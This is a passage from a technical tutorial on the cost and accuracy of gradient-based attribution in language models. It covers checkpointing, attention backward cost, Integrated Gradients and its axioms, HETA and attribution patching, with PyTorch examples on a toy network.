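Figures for LoRA, a method of adapting language models, agree with this count. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and trains small additional ones, so it skips nearly all the weight gradients but still has to pass derivatives back through every layer. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, citing 2025 work by Schulman and colleagues, reports that LoRA uses about 67% of the computation of full training, or two units out of three.

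Liu and colleagues timed an input gradient for one of their Jacobian Scopes examples. On an NVIDIA RTX A4000, a workstation GPU, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds, with parameter gradients turned off. Going by the count, the two times should be roughly equal. The backward pass may have been shorter because it started at the last-layer vector and skipped the large matrix that turns it into logits. This is a single measurement on one prompt, and times this short also depend on how quickly the software can start each GPU operation. Still, the measurement supports the practical conclusion that computing the gradient adds little to the time needed to run the model.

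### Many examples in one pass

A batch of independent examples needs only one backward pass. If the output number is the sum of one logit from each example, the derivative with respect to the first example's input involves only the first example's logit, because the others don't depend on that input. The following code computes the gradient of zA at (2, 1) and (2, 3) together, using the small network from the hook example:

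```python
model.float()                            # back to 32-bit
batch = torch.tensor([[2., 1.], [2., 3.]], requires_grad=True)
zA = model(batch)[:, 0]
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(zA.sum(), batch)      # [[1., 5.], [2., 4.]]
```

Taking the mean instead of the sum would divide every gradient by the number of examples, so the scores for one input would depend on the batch size. The ranking of its features would not change.

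A batch requires as much arithmetic as separate passes over its examples, but it takes less time because a GPU handles one large matrix multiplication more efficiently than many small ones. It needs memory for all the examples at once, so the largest practical batch is often small for long texts.

Batch normalisation in training mode makes each example's output depend on the other examples, because it subtracts the batch average from each unit's value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If the small network applied it to h1 and h2, each unit's normalised values would add up to a constant over the batch, and so would the zA values, whatever the inputs were. The code above would then return zero gradients for every example, apart from rounding error.

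In a network with further non-linear layers, the result is usually not zero, which makes the mistake harder to spot. Each row then describes how one example's input affects the batch's summed output. *Structural implications of batch normalization* makes the stronger claim that quantities such as individual gradients no longer exist, and that the remaining derivatives are tedious to interpret. Calling `model.eval()` makes the examples independent again.

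### Many outputs

Summing doesn't help with several outputs of the same example. The sum zA + zB has the gradient (3, 6), which can't be split back into (1, 5) and (2, 1). Each row of the Jacobian needs its own seed, but the library can process the seeds as a batch:

```python
x = torch.tensor([2., 1.], requires_grad=True)
z = net(x)
(J,) = torch.autograd.grad(z, x, grad_outputs=torch.eye(2),
                           is_grads_batched=True)    # [[1., 5.], [2., 1.]]
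```

JAX does the same by applying `jax.vmap` to the backward function. In an example from its documentation, 128 seeds took 70.5 milliseconds in a loop and 3.46 milliseconds as a batch, which is about 20 times faster. But the model in that example has three weights and four data points, so nearly all of the loop's time went to starting each pass. Batching saves much less time on a large model, because a single seed already keeps the GPU busy.

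When a function has few inputs and many outputs, forward mode is the better choice because it computes the Jacobian one column per pass. A classifier with 20 input features and 1,000 classes needs 20 forward-mode passes for the full Jacobian, compared with 1,000 backward passes.

A language model has many inputs and many outputs. LLaMA-3.2 1B computes the logits for its 128,256 possible tokens by multiplying a single last-layer vector of 2,048 numbers by a fixed matrix, so the gradients of those 2,048 numbers are enough to work out the gradients of all the logits. At 0.027 seconds each, the 2,048 gradients would take about 55 seconds to compute for a single prediction, and storing them would need 2,048 times as much memory as storing one.

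Few questions need the whole Jacobian. To test how much is lost by computing only part of it, Liu and colleagues replaced the single direction that Fisher Scope normally uses with the 256 most sensitive ones, which takes 256 backward passes. On 1,000 passages with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the extra directions only slightly improved the scores in a test that removed the highest-ranked tokens.

Attribution graphs need far more targets. Each node is a hidden state, the vector that one layer produces for one token, and each edge shows how much one hidden state contributed to another in the next layer. A single backward pass from the output gives a score for every hidden state. Computing the edges takes many more passes, because each hidden state in a layer is a separate target that needs its own backward pass to the layer below. The long tool-using tasks that Tan and colleagues studied averaged 12,374 tokens,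 which makes about 445,000 hidden states across the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B.

To speed this up, they placed many targets along the batch dimension. The trick works because copies of an input are independent examples. With two copies of (2, 1) and a different output for each, one ordinary backward pass gives both rows of the Jacobian:

```python
copies = torch.tensor([[2., 1.], [2., 1.]], requires_grad=True)
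z = model(copies)
(J,) = torch.autograd.grad(z[0, 0] + z[1, 1], copies)    # [[1., 5.], [2., 1.]]
```

Batching doesn't remove the arithmetic for each target, so Tan and colleagues also reduced the number of targets. They gave each hidden state a single score instead of one for each of its 2,560 entries, and dropped targets whose scores were below a threshold. They say building a graph of individual entries all at once is often infeasible for long inputs.

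### Memory and checkpointing

Memory often runs out before arithmetic becomes the limit, because the number of values stored for the backward pass grows with both the depth of the network and the length of the text. Generating text avoids this problem because the program can discard most of a layer's values as soon as the next layer has used them.

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers between layers. Within each layer, the backward pass needs the inputs to the normalisation steps, the queries, keys, values and output of the attention calculation, and several wider vectors from the feed-forward part. These total about 61,000 numbers per token, 15 times the width of the model. For 10,000 tokens at two bytes per number, they take up 1.2 GB per layer and 39 GB for the whole model, in addition to 16 GB for the weights.

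This estimate assumes a fused attention kernel. Without one, the attention weights would take 6.4 GB per layer, or 205 GB in total, because each of a layer's 32 attention heads has a table of 10,000 × 10,000 weights. Computing logits for every position adds 2.6 GB at 16 bits, which is avoidable when the explanation concerns only one position.

Freezing the weights should reduce memory use further, but in PyTorch it does not always do so. *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation* (2024) found that version 2.2.1 stored a convolution layer's input whenever a gradient had to pass through the layer, even if the weights were frozen and the backward pass did not need that input. The saving therefore depends on the type of layer and the version of the library. `torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated()`, which the paper used for its measurements, reports the actual peak.

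Checkpointing saves memory by doing some of the computation twice. The forward pass keeps a few values, called checkpoints, and discards the rest. During the backward pass, the program recomputes the discarded values when it needs them by running part of the forward pass again from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

In a network of 100 equal layers, ordinary differentiation stores the values for all 100. With a checkpoint every 10 layers, the program stores 10 checkpoints plus the values for the 10 layers it is currently working through, or 20 layers' worth in all. Each layer runs forward twice, which raises the computation for an input gradient from the equivalent of about two forward passes to three. For n layers with a checkpoint every k layers, the storage is n/k + k. This is smallest when k is the square root of n, and with that spacing memory grows with the square root of the depth.

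A program can save more memory by placing new checkpoints inside each stretch as it recomputes it. Griewank (1992) showed in *Achieving Logarithmic Growth of Temporal and Spatial Complexity in Reverse Automatic Differentiation* that both the memory and the repeated work then only need to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. With 1,024 layers, repeatedly halving the stretches takes about 10 checkpoints and up to 10 extra runs of each layer, while the square-root scheme stores 64 layers' worth of values and runs each layer once more. Few language models are deep enough to need this method.

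In a transformer, the natural place for a checkpoint is the boundary between layers, since a layer's input takes only a fifteenth of the space of the values inside it. For Llama 3.1 8B and 10,000 tokens, the 32 checkpoints take 2.6 GB and the layer being recomputed takes 1.2 GB. That is 3.8 GB instead of 39 GB. In PyTorch, the call for each layer is:

```python
from torch.utils.checkpoint import checkpoint

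x = checkpoint(layer, x, use_reentrant=False)
```

The last argument matters for attribution because PyTorch's older, reentrant checkpointing does not work with `torch.autograd.grad`. Hugging Face's Transformers has applied its checkpointing option only in training mode, so the option can silently do nothing after `eval()`. Users of ready-made models can check for this by comparing peak memory with checkpointing on and off.

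### Attention over long inputs

The estimate of one extra forward pass assumes that one factor in each multiplication is fixed. This is true when multiplying by weight matrices, but in attention both factors are computed from the text. Suppose Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of one head for n tokens, with one row of d numbers per token. The forward pass computes the scores S from Q·Kᵀ, applies softmax to each row to get the attention weights P, and multiplies P by V. Each of the two matrix products takes n²·d multiplications.

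Each product has two factors that need derivatives, so the backward pass needs four products of the same size. Deng, Fan and Li (2026), in *LazyFlash*, write them out, with dO for the incoming derivative:

| Derivative for | Product |
|---|---|
| values | Pᵀ·dO |
| attention weights | dO·Vᵀ |
| queries | dS·K, divided by √d |
| keys | dSᵀ·Q, divided by √d |

Here dS is the derivative with respect to the scores, computed from the derivative with respect to the attention weights using the softmax rule. That rule takes only on the order of n² operations. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and freezing the model's weights doesn't reduce this number.

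When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on long texts, attention took 547 milliseconds in the forward pass and 1,430 milliseconds in the backward pass for each small batch. The backward pass took more than twice as long (2.6 times) partly because FlashAttention, the fused kernel they used, does not store the table of scores. The backward pass therefore has to recompute Q·Kᵀ, which brings it to five matrix products, compared with two in the forward pass.

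Their own method, LazyFlash, cut the backward time to 507 milliseconds. It randomly skips some of the query blocks that receive little gradient and scales up the ones it keeps to compensate. The gradient is correct on average, which is enough for training because it combines many steps. An attribution usually relies on a single pass, so the random skipping would add noise to the scores.

Attention's share of the computation depends on the length of the text. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 218 million weights, so it needs about 218 million multiplications per token outside the two attention products. At 10,000 tokens, the attention products add about 41 million per token, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, 5,000 on average. The full backward pass then takes about 1.2 times as much computation as the forward pass. At 100,000 tokens, attention accounts for most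 of the computation and the ratio is closer to two.

### A budget for 10,000 tokens

We can use these figures to compare methods for explaining one prediction of Llama 3.1 8B from a 10,000-token prompt. A forward pass takes about 83 trillion multiplications and as many additions. On a GPU that sustains 166 trillion operations per second, a little over half the peak rate of an NVIDIA A100, the pass takes one second.

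| Method | Passes | Cost in forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward | 2.2 | 2 seconds |
| Gradients at 20 points on a path | 20 forward and 20 backward | 44 | 44 seconds |
| Removing each token in turn | 10,000 forward | 5,000 to 10,000 | 1.4 to 2.8 hours |
| One second derivative per token | 10,000 forward and backward, differentiated again | 44,000 | 12 hours |

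The second row is for Integrated Gradients with 20 points, the number Liu and colleagues used to compare it with their own scores. The points are independent, so they can run as a batch if there is enough memory. With a batch of 20, even the checkpointed values would take about 77 GB.

The lower figure for removing tokens comes from reusing the keys and values of all earlier tokens, since removing a token does not change them. This halves the computation on average. Removing larger pieces reduces it much further. If the prompt has 400 sentences of 25 tokens each, removing each sentence in turn takes about as much computation as 200 forward passes, or a little over three minutes. A gradient can also narrow the choice to a few dozen tokens, which the user then removes one at a time.

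The gap is wider for components inside a model. Activation patching, which replaces one component's value and observes the output, needs a separate forward pass for each component. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) says that scoring every component this way takes too much computation, and instead estimates all the scores with one forward and one modified backward pass. An ordinary gradient at the inner activations also takes one forward and one backward pass, and gives a first-order estimate of every component's effect.

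Second-order methods use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each partial derivative changes with each input. The prompt has 41 million input numbers (10,000 × 4,096), so its Hessian has 1.7 × 10¹⁵ entries, far too many to store. A program can instead compute a Hessian-vector product, the rate at which the whole gradient changes along one direction. This takes about twice as much computation as the gradient.

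The order of the two differentiations affects the speed. In an example from JAX's documentation with 1,200 inputs, running forward mode over the gradient computation took 3.1 milliseconds, two backward passes took 11.7, and building the full Hessian took 38.2. This small example mainly shows that forward mode should be the outer differentiation. At realistic sizes, building the full Hessian would be far slower relative to the other two methods.

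The last row of the table assumes one Hessian-vector product per token. The formulas in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* require at least that many, because they estimate each token's second-order effect with random directions confined to that token's embedding. They also require a separate forward pass for each token, with that token masked. Yet the paper reports only 1,230 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens on one A100, or 1.23 seconds per input.

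That time is too short for the formulas as written. A second test in the paper, on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, gives a similar 1.28 seconds per input. Even at the A100's peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second, a forward pass of GPT-J over 2,048 tokens takes about 0.08 seconds, so 1.28 seconds allows at most 16 passes. Masking each token separately would take 2,048 passes, or about half as much work with stored keys and values. Even the version that the paper calls full must therefore share or approximate much of the work.

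The paper's explicit shortcuts, splitting the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and using a simplified Hessian, further reduced the time from 1,230 to 580 seconds per 1,000 inputs, while the score on a token-removal test fell from 0.58 to 0.55. The windows can miss interactions between distant parts of a text, which are often what someone with a 10,000-token prompt is looking for. The reported times don't match the formulas, so they are a poor basis for predicting how long a prompt of that length would take. Timing a single long input would be more reliable.

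## Sensitivity and contribution

Computing a gradient is so much faster than removing the inputs one at a time that it is tempting to let the gradient stand in for removal. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. The gradient gives the effect of a small change in an input.
2. The effect of a small change predicts the effect of removing the input.
3. So the inputs with large gradients are the important ones.

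Statement 1 is the definition of a derivative, but Statement 2 is a claim about how a particular network behaves far from a particular input, and it is often false.

### Saturation

The function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) climbs steeply from 0 at x = 0, then levels off just below 1. At x = 1 its value is 0.993, all of it due to the input, since f(0) = 0. But its slope there is only 5e^(−5), or about 0.034. Using that slope to predict the effect of setting x to zero would give a fall of 0.034, while the actual fall is about 29 times larger. This is called saturation, where the gradient is near zero because the output has levelled off, even though the input mattered.

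*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single ReLU, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input's score stays zero however it is rescaled.

When the softmax at the end of a classifier causes the saturation, taking the gradient of the difference between two classes' logits avoids it. This does not help with saturation inside the network, such as in an attention layer that already puts nearly all its weight on one token.

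The gradient can also be large when an input contributes little, as with the sine ripple from the discussion of logits, which is steep but barely changes the output.

### Inputs that back each other up

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, which is above the cap, so both partial derivatives are zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, as the gradient predicts. But setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0, a change the zero gradient does not predict.

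Removing one input at a time also fails here, because it gives both inputs a score of zero even though together they account for the whole output. The same can happen when a prompt states a fact twice. Removing either mention leaves the model's answer unchanged, so neither appears to matter.

The opposite problem occurs when each input has an effect only if the other is present. If the output is the smaller of two inputs and both are 1, removing either one lowers the output by 1. The two effects add up to 2, but the output was only 1. So even a perfect prediction of the effect of each single removal would not determine how much each input contributed.

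### Three scores for the same logit

At (2, 1) the small network's logit zA is 5, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0. There are several ways to divide the difference between x1 and x2:

| Score | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Fall in zA when one input becomes 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient (1, 5) by the input (2, 1) elementwise, which gives (2, 5). *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that each product is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if that input were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope of zA at (2, 1) stays constant as the input goes to zero. It does for x2, so the estimate of 5 is exact. For x1, the ReLU on a2 switches off when x1 falls below 1, so zA actually falls by 3 instead of the estimated 2.

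The scores add up to 7, while zA is 5, because they leave out the bias. Around (2, 1), zA equals x1 + 5·x2 − 2, and the −2 comes from the constant −1 in a1, which the output layer doubles, rather than from either input. Shrikumar and colleagues give a more extreme example, a ReLU with a bias of −10. When its input is just above 10, its output is just above 0, but gradient times input gives the input a score of just over 10, leaving −10 for the bias.

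Setting one input to zero shows what would happen if that input alone were different. The scores, 3 and 5, are exact, but they overlap because both include the part of x1's contribution to zA that depends on x2 being present.

The Integrated Gradients attributions for the two inputs sum to 5. Each one measures how much its input contributes to the rise from 0 to 5 when both inputs grow from the baseline in proportion.

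### How Integrated Gradients works

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over the whole way from the baseline to the input instead of taking it only at the end. With x for the input, x′ for the baseline, and α for the fraction of the way travelled, the score of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average partial derivative along the straight line, and the factor in front is the distance that input i travels.

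In the small network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α). On this line, a1 is 4α − 1, which is negative for the first quarter, and a2 is α, which is positive throughout. In the first quarter, only the second ReLU is active, so zA = −(x1 − x2) and the gradient is (−1, 1). After that, both are active and the gradient is (1, 5).

```
x1:  2 · (0.25·(−1) + 0.75·1)  =  1
x2:  1 · (0.25·1    + 0.75·5)  =  4
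```

The scores must add up to the difference in output. To see why, call the output along the line g(α) = f(x′ + α·(x − x′)). By the chain rule, its rate of change is

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. The two are still equal if the line crosses a few points where a ReLU makes f non-differentiable, because the argument only requires f to be continuous and to have a gradient at almost every point of the line.

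With a single input, the score is the difference in output, so the score for the saturated function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) is 0.993 instead of 0.034. For the two redundant inputs, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each input scores one half.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the line, which the following code runs as a batch:

```python
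def integrated_gradients(f, x, base, m=50):
    alpha = torch.arange(1, m + 1) / m
    path = base + alpha[:, None] * (x - base)
    path.requires_grad_()
    (g,) = torch.autograd.grad(f(path).sum(), path)
    return (x - base) * g.mean(0)

f = lambda v: model(v)[:, 0]                     # zA
x, base = torch.tensor([2., 1.]), torch.zeros(2)
scores = integrated_gradients(f, x, base)        # [1.04, 4.04]
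gap = scores.sum() - (f(x[None]) - f(base[None]))    # 0.08
```

The last line checks the error. The scores should sum to the difference in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise increasing m if they do not.

| Steps | x1 | x2 | Sum (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 4.04 | 5.08 |

With one step and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times input, as Sarpong and Commey note. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation system. Accurate scores require a small gap between the sum and the correct total, but a small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy because errors in different scores can cancel.

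### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that told a bad attribution method apart from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input. They therefore argued from properties that any attribution should have:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output differs too, that feature gets a non-zero score |
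| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero |
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values, in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores |

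The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the flat ReLU example shows. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. These percentages rely on the scores adding up to the total that completeness requires.

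*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists another property, affine scale invariance. If someone shifts or stretches the input and the baseline in the same way and adjusts the network to match, the scores stay the same. This solves the problem with zero points described in the fourth section. For example, if the network receives x2 − 1 instead of x2, the baseline moves from 0 to −1, and x2 still gets a score of 4.

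The axioms do not rule out the other problem from that section. Adding 10·x1 to both logits raises the score of x1 for zA from 1 to 21. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two networks produce the same probabilities but different logits.

The axioms narrow the choice of attribution method but leave more than one. In 2004, Eric Friedman proved a theorem about cost sharing in economics that covers dummy, completeness, implementation invariance and linearity. Sundararajan and colleagues take it to show that only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy all four. They also prove that, among single paths, only the straight line always satisfies symmetry. Averages over several paths can satisfy all the axioms too. One example is the Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results.

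Integrated Gradients and Shapley–Shubik can disagree sharply. For a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley–Shubik gives each input one half, because the output is 0 while either input is at its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

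### The baseline, the path and the points between

Every score from Integrated Gradients is relative to a baseline, and the choice can reverse a ranking. The following scores all explain zA at (2, 1):

| Baseline | zA at the baseline | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets a contribution of zero, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, for example, the black pixels in a photograph of a black cat all get zero.

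Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. The second condition matters because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attribution would partly describe the change. They used a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for each word of a text. Although the zero vector does not stand for any word, they defend it on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, which makes zero the natural limit of unimportance.

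Another reply is to average over many baselines. Sarpong and Commey describe expected gradients, which draws the baselines from the training data. The scores then add up to the output minus its average over the baselines. For the three baselines in the table, the average scores are 1.33 for x1 and 3 for x2, and their sum of 4.33 is 5 minus the average zA of 0.67. Shrikumar and colleagues did something similar for DNA with their own method, averaging over several shuffled versions of each sequence. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary point, but someone still has to choose the set of baselines. For example, a blood pressure reading may contribute a lot to a prediction of risk when the patient is compared with typical patients, but very little when the patient is compared with others in intensive care, and both answers can be correct.

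The scores depend on the path even when the baseline is fixed. Starting from (0, 0), raising x1 to 2 first leaves zA at 0, and raising x2 then brings it to 5, so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 5. In the other order, raising x2 brings zA to 2 and raising x1 adds 3, so the scores are 3 and 2. The Shapley–Shubik average of the two orders is 1.5 and 3.5, and the straight line gives 1 and 4. All four splits add up to 5, so the error check cannot distinguish between them. The usual argument for the straight line is symmetry, which is persuasive when there is no reason to put one input first.

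The points along the path from the baseline to the input can also be unrealistic. A photograph at 30% brightness is still a photograph, but a word's embedding scaled to 30% usually corresponds to no word at all. The network was never trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real ones. Completeness doesn't prevent this problem, because these gradients change how the attribution is divided among the input features without changing the total.

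Some variants are designed to stay closer to real data. Blur Integrated Gradients moves from a heavily blurred image to the sharp one. Guided Integrated Gradients adjusts the path according to the gradients along it, but this gives up symmetry, as Sarpong and Commey point out. Removal can also produce unrealistic inputs, since an image with a grey square or a sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data.

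### Second-order terms

Instead of taking gradients at many points, one can add curvature at a single point. The second-order Taylor estimate for a change d is

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + gradient · d + ½ · dᵀ·H·d

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the second derivative is −0.168. The estimated fall when x goes to zero grows from 0.034 to 0.118, which is better but still far from 0.993. Deep in a saturated region the curvature is nearly as small as the slope.

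*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* uses second derivatives to explain a language model's next token. Its starting point is that a partial derivative can be zero while a larger change in the same input still changes the output. The score of each earlier token is

flow × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × masking effect)

The flow term tracks attention from layer to layer, weighted by the size of the information passed on, to measure how much reaches the predicted position. For the curvature term, the method multiplies the Hessian of the token's log-probability by random vectors and sums the absolute values of the results. The masking term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token.

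The curvature formula covers less than its motivation suggests. The random vectors cover only one token's embedding, and the method keeps only the part of the result for that same embedding, so it leaves out the part of the Hessian that describes how two tokens interact. The formula also ignores the sign of the curvature and the size of the change from removing the token, so it does not give the second-order term in the Taylor estimate.

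The second-order term also does not solve the paper's example of saturation, log(1 + e^z) for very negative z. At z = −10, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.00005. Raising z by 15 increases the function by about 5, but the second-order estimate of the increase is only 0.006. In a ReLU network like the running example, the Hessian is zero wherever it exists.

The masking term can detect saturation because it measures a real change in the model's output. In the running example, setting x2 to zero lowers the probability of class A from 0.73 to 0.05, a divergence of 1.66. Setting x1 to zero lowers both logits by 3 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the masking effect of x1 is 0.

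The paper tests the method on GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Phi-3 (14 billion), Llama 3.1 (70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3 billion). One test uses 2,000 passages that each combine part of a story with a few sentences of science, followed by a question about the science. The score is the share of attribution on the relevant science words minus the share on the story. On GPT-J, Integrated Gradients scored −0.34 and HETA scored 4.80. But HETA's attributions are never negative, and if they add up to 1, as the definition requires, the score cannot exceed 1, so the published numbers must be on some other scale.

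HETA also did much better than Integrated Gradients on tests that disturb the input according to the attribution scores, with 10.3 against 1.87 on one dataset. Some of that advantage may arise because HETA masks every token to compute its scores, which already captures much of what these tests measure. The paper reports that removing any of HETA's three terms made the results worse.

### Attribution patching

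The same first-order estimate works inside a network. Activation patching takes two prompts, such as one about Barcelona and one about Beijing, runs the model on the first, and replaces one component's activation with its value from the second. The change in the output is that component's effect. Attribution patching estimates this effect without making the replacement:

estimated effect = gradient at the activation · (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first)

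Attribution patching is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline. It uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching each component.

With (2, 1) as the first input of the small network and (0, 0) as the second, the results for zA are:

| Component | Activation | Estimated effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 → −1 | −8 | −6 |
| h1 | 3 → 0 | −6 | −6 |
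| a2 | 1 → 0 | +1 | +1 |
| h2 | 1 → 0 | +1 | +1 |

The estimates for h1 and h2 are exact because zA is a weighted sum of them. The estimate for a1 is too large because its ReLU's output stops changing once the input falls to zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) therefore applied the method to neurons after their non-linear function.

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used it as a filter, ranking components by their estimated effects and then actually patching the top ones. An estimate that is too large leads to only one unnecessary check, but a component with a large effect and a tiny estimate may never be checked. They found two common causes of such misses.

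Gradients can badly underestimate the effect of patching when attention is saturated. When only one key varies, the attention weight on its token is an S-shaped function of its score. Suppose patching lowers the score from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88, but a linear estimate from the slope at 6 gives a drop of only 0.02. Recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key, and using the gradient only from the attention weights onward, avoids this error. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

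The other is cancellation, which can occur when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10%, as −0.99, reduces the estimated total to 0.01. To find such cases, Kramár and colleagues blocked the gradient through one layer at a time, computed a new estimate each time, and averaged the absolute values. This takes up to one extra backward pass per layer.

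Even without the corrections, attribution patching found the largest effects with less computation than every alternative tested, including patching random groups of components. Recomputing the softmax removed many of the remaining misses among queries and keys. Blocking layers recovered some of the worst-ranked neurons on single prompts, but helped less when averaging over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt. The method can still miss large effects, but patching random subsets of the low-ranked components puts a statistical limit on the largest effect still missing.

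### Measuring and correcting the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the error on 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest actual effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of effects, and it was usually highest on tasks that required recalling a fact.

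The correction adds the term ½ · dᵀ·H·d, which requires one Hessian-vector product per component. It reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. On Llama 3.1 8B, in a task where the model must identify which of two people received something, the error fell from 19.8% to 8.4%. On Pythia-410M, the error on the same task rose from 22% to 47% because the change in activation was too large for a second-order estimate.

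Splitting the change into five smaller steps, with a new gradient and Hessian product at each, brought that error down to 18%. Smaller steps also help with the saturated function 1 − e^(−5x), where five steps estimate a fall of 0.867, compared with 0.118 from a single step. The actual fall is 0.993.

Some of the remaining error needs an explanation other than curvature. Zhang and Wang also ran Integrated Gradients along each component's change. By completeness, the estimate should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On Pythia-410M, the error was 17% with 10 steps and no lower with 35. On three fact-recall tasks, it was between 32% and 64% with 10 steps. If more steps do not help, curvature is probably not the main cause. The estimated and actual replacements may have differed, or the arithmetic may have been too imprecise.

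Zhang and Wang argue that earlier fixes are incomplete because they address the non-linearity next to the component, while most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network. They found almost no correlation (0.04) between the two. But their comparison leaves out Kramár and colleagues' corrected method, which works on smaller components, so the argument relies on that general finding.

The correction takes one forward and two backward passes for each component, while patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. There seems to be little reason, then, to correct a doubtful estimate instead of patching the component.

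A follow-up by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, does use real patches. They noticed that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They therefore patch a small sample of components that covers the whole range of estimates, and add the sample's median error to every estimate they did not check. They use the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

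With 256 measurements per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. The errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned from some fact-recall prompts reduced the error in the average effects on other prompts by 75% to 79% for the attention heads of two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

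### Slopes against larger changes in 2026

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, compared gradients with the effects of large changes to attention. To translate the English "it" into German, a model must know the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. They forced one attention head at a time to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as that noun, and measured how often the model then preferred the right translation. They also computed the gradient of a loss with respect to the original attention weight, to see whether it identified the heads where forcing attention would help.

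For three heads, they set the attention to 11 values from 0.01 to 0.99 and computed the gradient at each. In individual examples the gradient rose and fell irregularly and even changed sign, but its average over the dataset changed steadily in one direction. A positive gradient at a head's normal attention therefore doesn't show that a large increase in attention would help with a particular sentence.

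The averaged gradients were useful for ranking heads. Maka and colleagues measured this with average precision, which is 1 when a ranking puts all the helpful heads first. With a loss that compared the right word with the wrong ones, average precision was between 0.45 and 0.68 across seven settings on four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. With the ordinary loss for the right word alone, it was below 0.04 in six of the seven settings, which strongly supports contrasting one answer with another. Even with the better loss, they used gradients only to choose about 3% of the candidates, which they then tested directly.

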